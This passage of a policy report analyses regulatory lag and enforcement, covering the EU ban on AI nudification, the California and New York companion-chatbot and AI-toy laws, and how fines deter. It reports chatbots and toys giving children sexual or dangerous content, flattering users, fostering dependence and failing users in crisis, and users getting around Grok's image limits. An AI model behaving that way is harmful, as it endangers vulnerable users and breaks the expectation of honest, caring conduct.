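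The European Commission acknowledged that the AI Act did not ban systems capable of producing this material. On 10 March 2026, national governments added a ban to their position on the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk rules. The next day, political groups in the European Parliament agreed to include one. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

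The Grok scandal clearly prompted the ban, although the amending regulation does not mention Grok. The reason given there is the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, and of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to Grok. TNW reports that the ban was never meant to be part of the Omnibus, and its *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that Parliament made it a condition of any deal.

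The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. Grok's feature would probably have broken this rule. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material.

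The table compares the three cases.

| Part of the lag | Dressers | Rear seat-belt reminders | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public warning to decision to make a rule | 29 months (June 2015 to November 2017) | About 5 years (2007 to July 2012) | 2.5 months (late December 2025 to March 2026) |
| From decision to final text | 5 years (to November 2022) | 12.5 years (to January 2025) | 3.5 months (to 29 June 2026) |
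| From final text to compliance | 9 months (to September 2023, after Congress intervened) | 32 months (to September 2027, as first published) | 5 months (to 2 December 2026) |
| Replacement of older products | 15 years on average | Many years, as old cars wear out | Potentially days, through an update or shutdown |

The EU's ban applied a little over 11 months after the Grok feature appeared, but nudification software was already notorious in June 2019, when an app called DeepNude appeared and its maker withdrew it within days. Measured from then, the lag was almost seven and a half years, most of it before legislators decided to act.

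The lag has not fully ended, even though the EU's ban on AI nudification has begun to apply. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban began to apply, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that draft guidelines on how to apply the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

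Several circumstances made the ban unusually quick. The harm was visible in the images, so nobody needed years of injury data. Legislators could describe the forbidden output without designing a test or setting an acceptable rate. They were also already considering the Omnibus, which they had to finish before August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. None of these circumstances applies to dependence on a chatbot, which develops slowly and in private and which legislators cannot ban by describing a forbidden output.

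Malaysia and Indonesia used existing powers to block Grok without waiting for a new law. Under pressure, xAI limited the image feature to paying subscribers, then disabled it for everyone in places where such images were illegal. AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restriction.

### Why rules are late

GAO asked NHTSA officials about five of the rules Congress had ordered. They named political or agency priorities as an important factor in four cases, the complexity of the subject in three, and a lack of resources in two. They blamed the review process in one case and the number of public comments in one. The sample is small, and officials may prefer to blame their political superiors, but other evidence also shows that priorities matter. NHTSA classified 42 of the 47 rulemakings it began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020 as deregulatory. An executive order at the time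 required agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one.

The seat-belt rule for motor coaches shows that an agency can work quickly when it wants a rule. NHTSA started work in 2009 and had done most of the research by the time Congress ordered the rule in 2012. It finished in November 2013, less than five months after the deadline. The proposal drew more than 130 comments, while officials said 10 to 15 was typical for cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA followed the same basic procedure for this rule as for rules that took more than a decade, so procedure alone cannot explain the longest delays.

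Procedure still slows rulemaking, particularly at CPSC, which must show that its rule is the least burdensome adequate option. Deadlines do little to counter this. Gosselar found that under President George W. Bush, CPSC had only once gone from advance notice to final rule within the 14 months the law allows.

Gathering evidence can take years even when everyone wants the rule. NHTSA had to develop a new crash procedure and a new dummy to write a side-impact test for children's car seats, and by 2022 the work had taken more than ten years. Evidence can also become outdated during a delay. NHTSA assessed replacement tyres in 2017 to prepare minimum standards for fuel efficiency and grip on wet roads. By December 2024 those data no longer represented the tyres in use, so the agency was collecting new data. A study of a chatbot could become outdated sooner, within months.

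Legislators sometimes delay a rule by setting requirements that are hard to meet together. In 2015 Congress asked for a tyre-pressure warning system that could be reset after an owner rotated or replaced the tyres, but not in a way that made it miss an underinflated tyre. Nine years later NHTSA was still working out how to meet both requirements.

NHTSA's workload also grew while its budget did not. Its rulemaking budget in 2021 was $23.8 million, 4% less in real terms than in 2012. When the recall of Takata air bags grew to tens of millions of vehicles, it took up the time of lawyers who were also working on a rule about sending recall notices electronically. NHTSA later issued more rules, which it partly credits to extra money from the 2021 law. But a new president with different priorities also took office that year, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the increase was due to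 the money.

Industry opposition clearly delayed some rules. In the 1990s crib makers denied that loose slats were a design problem, and the organisation that writes the voluntary standard refused to strengthen it. The organisation issued a stronger version in 1999, after CPSC had threatened a mandatory rule, and CPSC then stopped work on its own rule. But industry support was not enough to make a rule for cigarette lighters a priority. Lighter makers asked CPSC for a mandatory standard in 2001 because many cheap imports did not follow the voluntary one, and more than six years later CPSC had not proposed it.

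Once a suitable test exists, political priority therefore seems to have the most influence on how long a rule takes, because it determines who works on the rule and whether the draft moves forward. Where no test exists, the rule must wait for research, and political will can shorten that wait only through earlier funding. Regulators of AI products could begin that research before they decide whether to make a rule, as NHTSA did for motor coaches.

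### What delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast people adopt the product. Suppose N people use it when the first harm occurs, the number of users doubles every d years, and each user suffers an average harm of h a year. After t years there are N × 2^(t/d) users. Adding up the harm over a lag of L years gives

H = hN × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table shows the result as a multiple of hN, the harm in one year at the original number of users.

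| Lag | Users double every year | Users double every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 44.7 | 6.0 |

If a product starts with ten million users and seriously injures one in 100,000 each year, it initially causes 100 serious injuries a year. Over a three-year lag in the rules, that adds up to about 1,010 injuries if use doubles every year, and 333 if it doubles every ten years.

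When a product gains users quickly, the last months of a delay are also the most harmful. Cutting a three-year lag by six months prevents 33% of the harm that would occur before the rule takes effect if users double every year, but only 18% if they double every ten years. An early rule that is slightly worse may therefore prevent more harm than a better one that arrives later, although a bad rule can also cause problems.

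The formula overstates harm over long periods because growth levels off. Ten million users doubling every year would become 41 billion after 12 years, several times the world's population. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in about 16 months to August 2026, but the number can double only a few more times. If a product's users double every year for two years and then stop increasing, a three-year lag results in 8.3hN of harm instead of 10.1hN.

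The harm per user may also fall, if the company fixes the fault or users learn to avoid it, or rise, if an update makes the product more harmful. If h halved every year while the number of users doubled, the annual harm would stay the same, and the total over a three-year delay would be 3hN. The formula also counts all the harm during the lag, but a rule would prevent only part of it. If the rule stops 40% of the injuries, the delay is responsible for 40% of H.

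For durable goods, harm continues after a rule takes effect because people keep using the old products. Suppose every dresser lasts exactly 15 years and people own equal numbers of every age. The old dressers would disappear at a steady rate, and the harm they did over those 15 years would equal 7.5 years of harm at the original rate, more than the harm during the five years CPSC spent writing its rule. Faster drafting would start this period earlier but not shorten it, so owners of old dressers would still need to anchor them to the wall. A chatbot company can replace every copy on its servers within days, so almost all the harm depends on how soon the rule takes effect and whether the company obeys it.

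## Companion chatbots and AI toys, which existing standards did not cover

Neither the United States nor the European Union had a safety standard for companion chatbots when the first reports linked them to suicides. Several laws came close to covering these chatbots, but each used a definition that left companionship out.

### Where companionship fell outside the law

American consumer product law applies to an "article", and it defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has mostly applied these terms to products like cribs and ladders. It is unclear whether a chatbot app is an article, or whether a teenager's growing dependence on one is an injury. Even if the CPSC could settle both questions, it would have to show that its rule was the least burdensome way to reduce the harm, and there was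 no agreed way to measure that harm.

Whether a product legally counts as a medical device depends on the purpose for which a company sells it, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determines largely from the company's own claims. An app that promises to treat depression is a medical device, but one that offers similar conversations as friendship usually isn't, even though some users will rely on it as therapy.

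The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and policing, but not companionship. The list covers emotion recognition only if the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion app that detects sadness in typed messages therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, although a toy that analyses a child's tone of voice might not. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation does apply to companion apps, but only in extreme cases.

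### AI toys

The gap is clearest in toys, which governments already regulate strictly as physical objects. Toys sold in the US must meet ASTM F963, a voluntary standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008. It covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, toxic chemicals, magnets and loud noises, but does not limit what a toy can say. A teddy bear could therefore pass every required test and still tell a child where to find matches. Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, similarly describes California's toy laws as protection against physical harms such as choking and poisoning.

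The EU has begun to close this gap. Its Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess a digital toy. But the regulation does not apply until August 2030, and manufacturers will still need a way to test whether a conversation harms a child.

The consumer group U.S. PIRG has tested seven AI toys. Giella's *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) reports that some discussed sex and drugs or explained where to find knives in a kitchen. One toy in the 2025 tests, the Kumma teddy bear, was sold for children as young as three and answered questions about sexual kinks and lighting matches. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily withdrew it. PIRG's next report, in November 2026, found that FoloToy had fixed the weak safeguards but had become less open about which AI model the bear used. The Miko 3 robot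 had become "much less clingy", and its chatbot could now be switched off. Another toy, the Ily Yeti, produced dangerous and mature content. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling two of the toys PIRG tested, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

These tests cannot show how often children hear such answers in ordinary play. But the tests show that bad publicity led to improvements in some toys within a year, faster than most rules do. Only the toys PIRG had tested improved, however, and a new manufacturer can repeat the same mistakes.

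Two states have temporarily banned the sale of chatbot toys. California's ban, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers the manufacture and sale of any toy for under-16s that includes a companion chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it will run from January 2027 until January 2031. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a five-year ban in November. It starts on 22 February 2027, too late for the 2026 Christmas season, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Violators could pay up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

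Padilla, who wrote the California bill, calls it a pause that gives legislators time to get the protections right. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and would rather study the problem first. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban would deny children useful technology and discourage investment.

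A temporary ban is reasonable when nobody has a good test and children have plenty of other toys. However, California's statute contains only the prohibition and its end date, and does not require any agency to develop a standard in the meantime, so the ban could expire in 2031 with the same gap in the law. The ban may also have a loophole, because the state's definition of a companion chatbot refers to sustaining a relationship across several interactions. A manufacturer could argue that the definition excludes a toy that keeps no memory of the child between conversations.

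### From the first deaths to the first laws

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man whose widow blamed his weeks of conversations with a chatbot in the Chai app. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta, a girl in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, within a year of starting to use AI chatbots at 13. Her family's case did not become widely known until 2025.

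Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. According to Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), he had formed a romantic and emotional relationship with a chatbot, which failed to direct him to help when he said he was struggling. His mother sued Character.AI, the company that ran the chatbot, in October 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents blame ChatGPT, but OpenAI has disputed responsibility. Suicide usually has several causes, and neither case can establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

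The length of the regulatory lag depends on which rule marks its end. The table gives the lag from both Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit, which brought the issue to wide public attention.

| Rule | Start | Months after the death | Months after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | 22 | 14 |
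| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | 34 | 26 |
| Main duties in California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | July 2027 | 40 | 32 |

Counting from the Belgian report would add 11 months to the first set of figures. New York passed a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, although Rowe (2025), in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, calls California's SB 243 the first such state law. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, eight weeks before California's.

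SB 243 passed quickly once the danger was public. Legislators introduced it in January 2025, three months after the lawsuit, and Newsom signed it on 13 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* records. The first laws were enacted sooner partly because they required less. They mainly require disclosure and a plan for users in crisis, while the two later laws restrict how the chatbot behaves.

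On the day he signed SB 243 in 2025, Newsom vetoed a much stricter California bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He objected that this might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). The objection had some merit, since no developer can prove that a language model will never produce a particular kind of answer. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child safety groups criticised its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Adam's Law followed in September 2026, with OpenAI's support.

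### Disclosure, crisis plans and time limits

A law changes what a company optimises if it forbids some designs, reduces the revenue from extra use, or makes the company pay for more of the harm. If it does none of these, the company has as much reason as before to make its chatbot hard to leave.

Disclosure rules barely change that incentive. The break reminders in *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) are also weak, because the bill requires them only during continuing interactions with users the company knows are minors. A child who has ten 20-minute conversations in a day might never see one.

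An earlier version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive engagement, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243*. Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reports that the state Senate voted 28 to 4 to pass a version with limits on manipulating engagement. The law Newsom signed does not include those limits.

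Adam's Law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the break reminders. The old duties appear to end in January 2027, while most of the new ones begin in July. As written, the statute therefore leaves California without the old duties and most of the new ones for six months.

Under SB 243, a company may operate a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, Adam's Law also requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that is safe, or to connect the child directly to a helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social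 media*, describes this as a duty to alert parents, but the company may choose the helpline instead.

There is little evidence yet on how well crisis plans work. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, partly because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. This suggests that a company can have a crisis plan and still fail many of the users who need it. It does not establish a breach of SB 243, which requires a protocol but does not set how often it must succeed.

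Time limits reduce what companies gain from extra use. From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. It will also require push notifications and long-term memory to be off by default. Only a parent with a linked account will be able to change these settings.

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's young users spend 20 minutes a day on it and 5% spend five hours, for an average of 34 minutes. A two-hour daily limit would lower the average to 25 minutes and end the most extreme use, where dependence is most likely. The company would still have a reason to persuade the lighter users to stay longer, and raising their time from 20 to about 29 minutes would bring the average back to 34. A child who reached the limit could also move to another company's chatbot.

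A less prominent part of the law comes closer to limiting the optimisation itself. A company may use children's personal information from a chatbot only for purposes such as providing the service, protecting users and complying with the law. Training a model on children's conversations to make the children return more often would arguably break this rule. The company could probably still run A/B tests and compare group averages, because privacy law generally treats aggregate figures differently from personal information.

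### New York's twelve barred features

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, focuses on the chatbot's behaviour. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The table compares them with the most similar provisions in Adam's Law.

| Barred in New York | Nearest provision in California |
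|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions | Against similar claims |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Against simulated romance and claims of a special understanding of the child |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Against asking for purchases to keep the relationship going |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Against excessive praise |
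| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Against encouraging emotional reliance |
| Using health or other personal details from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier | Long-term memory off unless a parent turns it on |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Regular notices that the child is talking to AI |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general bans them by regulation | None |
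| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Against encouraging these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Against discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, or helping to hide use |
| Putting engagement ahead of the safety guardrails | Against discouraging breaks or urging the child to return |
| Sexually explicit material | Against obscene or sexual abuse material |

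California generally requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour on its list. New York bans the feature outright, and a ban is harder to apply to software that varies its answers. If a million minors each receive ten answers a day, and the chatbot flatters them in one answer out of 100,000, it will give 100 banned answers a day. The statute allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation but does not settle whether each answer would count as a separate violation.

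New York's memory rule could also work against safety. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the rule bars the chatbot from using that information on Wednesday, even to offer help. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed to keep the child safe.

If a company removes a banned feature such as flattery from every variant it tests, its A/B tests cannot select for it. But testing will still favour any tactic that increases use and isn't banned, such as ending each conversation on a cliffhanger. New York's list of banned features is easier to update than California's because the attorney general can add features that simulate companionship. The only item that mentions engagement applies when engagement takes priority over the safety guardrails, so a company with weak guardrails could optimise heavily for engagement without breaking it.

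New York's very broad definition of a covered companion includes any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The law exempts systems for internal business use. It also exempts those that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, if they cannot discuss anything else. In *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Bot Mutiny thinks the text could cover general chatbots but notes that no court or regulator has confirmed this. Bot Mutiny also found a news report that the law would start in June 2027, which it could not reconcile with the bill's date of 1 January.

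In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objects that an earlier version of the bill would cut minors off from educational and research tools. This exaggerates the effect, because a general chatbot could stay available to minors if it dropped the barred features. They would still lose some useful behaviour. For example, a student who asked a chatbot what it thought of a novel could not receive an answer framed as its own opinion.

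### Rules about how companies design chatbots

In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules on human-like AI services that would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. None of the American provisions addresses so directly what a company optimises for. But the rule would be hard to enforce against a company that aimed for "retention" unless inspectors could see which metrics decided its A/B tests.

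Adam's Law is meant to influence design through risk assessment. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a company that lets children use it must evaluate the possible harms and take reasonable measures against them. These harms include severe psychological or emotional harm, which American consumer product law does not clearly cover. But under Adam's Law, such harm counts only if it is reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A company could argue that this excludes harm to unusually vulnerable children, although the simulation by Williams and colleagues suggests that optimisation can single out vulnerable users.

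Adam's Law also regulates claims to medical skill more effectively than device law does. It bars a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Because the rule applies to how the chatbot behaves, a company cannot avoid it by calling its product a friend.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's authors, compared the state's new technology laws with the safety design of cribs and car seats, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Adam's Law is less rigorous than car seat standards, which set results that a laboratory can measure. The law's risk assessment has no pass mark, and companies carry it out themselves. Independent audits will begin by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which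 probably include most makers of specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### Age checks and private lawsuits

Both states' laws pressure companies to find out who is using their chatbots. New York accepts a user's own word about age only if the user claims to be a minor. Otherwise, a company must use a reasonable method to check age before offering the barred features. It must provide more than one method, including one that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

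California lets companies either rely on age information from the device or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. A company that gives everyone these protections cannot lift the default time limits for a user until it knows the user is an adult. Adults who use the product heavily would therefore have a reason to prove their age.

Age checks determine which users get the safer version of a chatbot, but they do not make the other version safer. A company that earns most of its revenue from adults can therefore continue to optimise their version for engagement. The Belgian case shows that adults can be vulnerable too.

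Private lawsuits can make any harm the law recognises more expensive for companies. Under SB 243, people who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law lets a child sue for actual harm, but only over breaches of certain duties, which do not include the duty to carry out the risk assessment. If the harm is purely emotional, it must amount to serious distress. An earlier version of New York's bill also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

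### The fight over exemptions

A law's definitions determine which products it covers, so companies have good reason to lobby over them. McQue reported for NPR in September 2026 that Google was helping to write state chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes. She found that technology companies more broadly were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal requirements, including a disclaimer that chatbots are not sentient, a procedure for questions about self-harm, and a ban on gamified rewards. The ban would restrict a tactic for increasing use, much like the provision that California dropped from SB 243. The rule would be useful, but Google's support for it leaves open which products state laws should cover.

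Exempting general chatbots would matter because people form attachments to them too, as OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT indicate. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not cover Gemini.

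Exemptions can also depend on what a company knows about its users. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares a Hawaii bill that requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor with an Arizona bill that protects only minors with accounts. Safety advocates fear that a company could ignore strong signs that an unregistered user is a child. New York's law largely avoids this problem because it prohibits companies from offering the restricted features to anyone whose age they have not checked. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, objects to the wording about minors for different reasons.

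Outsiders other than companies also help write these laws. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced New York's bill, worked closely with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Outside drafting is less troubling when the participants are publicly known, because legislators and voters can judge whose interests a definition serves.

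### Fewer rules or a general duty

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepts that chatbots need rules to protect children but opposes much of what the states are doing. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws makes compliance difficult without protecting children well. Ambrose argues that mandatory age checks would force companies to collect more personal information, and that bans would deny children the benefits of the technology. The paper also advises against regulating time limits and making a "scapegoat" of sycophancy.

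State rules already differ. In California, a parent can turn on a chatbot's long-term memory for a 17-year-old, but in New York a chatbot is not allowed to use personal details from a 17-year-old's earlier sessions. A company operating in both states can build two versions or apply the stricter rule everywhere. California reduces some of the duplicate work by accepting risk assessments and audits that companies have done under similar laws.

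To protect privacy, Ambrose proposes an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Apps would check for this "child flag" without having to identify every adult. The idea is attractive for families that use it, but it would not protect children whose parents do not know about the setting or who borrow another device. California's use of age information from devices and app stores is a partial compromise.

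The advice on sycophancy is less convincing after OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more sycophantic. New York's ban may be too strict, but sycophancy is a reasonable subject for a rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues for a general duty of care instead. Under its proposal, Congress would require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, although 86% of those aged 9 to 17 use AI and 24% use it daily. It also argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to improve retention.

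A general duty has an advantage over a list of rules: a company that found that a new variant increased both use and distress could not defend releasing it by pointing out that no rule named the feature. The duty could therefore affect which measures companies consider before they choose a variant. The group's claim that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to catch the faults in ChatGPT for Teens is more speculative, because OpenAI already tests its models on conversations about self-harm and a duty to test does not ensure that the tests are good.

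A duty of "reasonable care" gives a small company little idea of what to build, and courts could take years to define it. A short list of clear bans could supplement the duty, just as American carmakers must both meet specific standards and fix defects. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, takes a related approach. It treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for injuries the chatbots cause.

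### Free speech and federal override

Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment. The provisions of the chatbot laws most vulnerable to such challenges are probably those that restrict lawful speech because of its content, such as New York's ban on personal opinions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because minors have free speech rights of their own.

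Rules about time limits and notifications may be easier to defend, since they apply whatever the chatbot is discussing. A rule requiring a factual notice that the user is talking to a machine should be easier still. Court rulings on age checks are harder to predict. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, but a general chatbot mostly produces material that minors have a right to see.

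The courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and the parties later settled without a final ruling. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* described her decision more broadly, as a rejection of the company's free speech defence. Adam's Law and New York's S9051B each allow the rest of the statute to survive if a court strikes down one part.

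Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them, but not state child safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California and New York passed their stricter chatbot laws after this one.

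A bipartisan Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would require "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the bill as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge. Parental controls avoid some of the free speech problem because the family, not the government, chooses the restrictions, but they protect only children whose parents use them.

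The effect of any federal law will depend on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum for state rules. A minimum would extend basic protection to states without a chatbot law and leave the stricter rules in California and New York in place. A maximum would give companies one set of rules but override stronger state laws, even where Congress had put nothing in their place. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media calls combining weak federal rules with an override of state law "a nonstarter", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

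## Fines and the capacity to enforce

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation of the state's companion chatbot law. Whether that deters a company depends on what it gains from a violation and how likely it is to be penalised. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

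For a company that weighs only money, let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance of a penalty and f its size. The company complies if

pf > G, or f > G/p

If a company gains $100 million from a breach and has a 10% chance of being penalized, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it. A $200 million fine would have an expected cost of only $20 million.

The threshold falls to $900 million if the authority also takes back the gain from a company it catches. It instead rises to about $1.33 billion if the company pays the fine three years after the gain and can earn 10% a year on the money until then.

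For a company that considers only the expected fine, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of a penalty, and it costs the government much less. Becker shows that the cheapest policy would then be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Regulators of AI products cannot follow that policy, because statutes cap most fines and no company can pay more than it has. Once a fine reaches its cap, regulators can deter more only by raising the chance of a penalty, which requires staff and evidence.

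### Penalty ceilings

The EU's AI Act sets different maximum fines for different breaches (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*; artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*; European Commission, *Article 101*).

| Breach | Highest fine |
|---|---|
| A prohibited practice, such as harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties for high-risk systems, or the duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine | €15 million or 3% |
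| False or misleading information given to a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including refusing access for an evaluation | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies. For small and medium-sized companies, national authorities must use the lower amount under the first three ceilings. A companion app company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000 for hiding that its chatbot is a machine.

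The percentages apply to turnover in the previous financial year, which favours a company that is growing fast. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so a 3% fine in 2026 would be at most about $390 million. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. At that rate, the 3% fine would equal less than four days' revenue, and a 7% fine a little over eight.

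American caps are lower. CPSC can seek up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. A toy company fined the maximum for each violation reaches the series cap at its 143rd, and further violations in the series don't increase the fine. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the cap deters only breaches that gain the company less than about $1.7 million. NHTSA's cap for a related series is about $139 million.

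The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order instead, and breaking that order can cost about $53,000 per violation.

### Counting violations

At New York's maximum fine per violation, the fines for about 4,300 violations would equal one day of OpenAI's revenue. How quickly a company reaches that number depends on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose a chatbot with a banned flattery feature is available to a million minors for 30 days and gives them 100 banned answers a day.

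| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature | 1 | $25,000 | 20 seconds |
| Each day that the company offers it | 30 | $750,000 | 10 minutes |
| Each banned answer | 3,000 | $75 million | 17 hours |
| Each minor who can use it | 1,000,000 | $25 billion | 230 days |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the penalty varies by a factor of a million. New York's law forbids companies to offer the features, which arguably fits counting violations per minor better than counting them per answer. A judge would be very unlikely to award $25 billion, because $25,000 is only the maximum per violation and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

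The uncertainty gives the attorney general leverage in settlement talks, but it prevents companies from estimating what a breach would cost. Legislators could remove most of the uncertainty by defining the unit for counting violations, for example one minor on one day.

European law mostly avoids the problem because authorities set a single fine for a breach, based on its gravity and duration and capped at a share of turnover. The European Commission's 2025 fine against the social network X included €45 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. X had about 102 million monthly users in the EU, so that part of the fine came to about 44 cents per user.

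### The fines on Facebook and Replika's maker

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was by far the largest for privacy in the world at the time, and it equalled about 33 days of the company's 2018 revenue. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day newspapers reported the amount, which suggests that investors expected the business to carry on much as before. The rise does not prove that the fine was too small, because investors had expected a large fine and may have been relieved to see the matter end.

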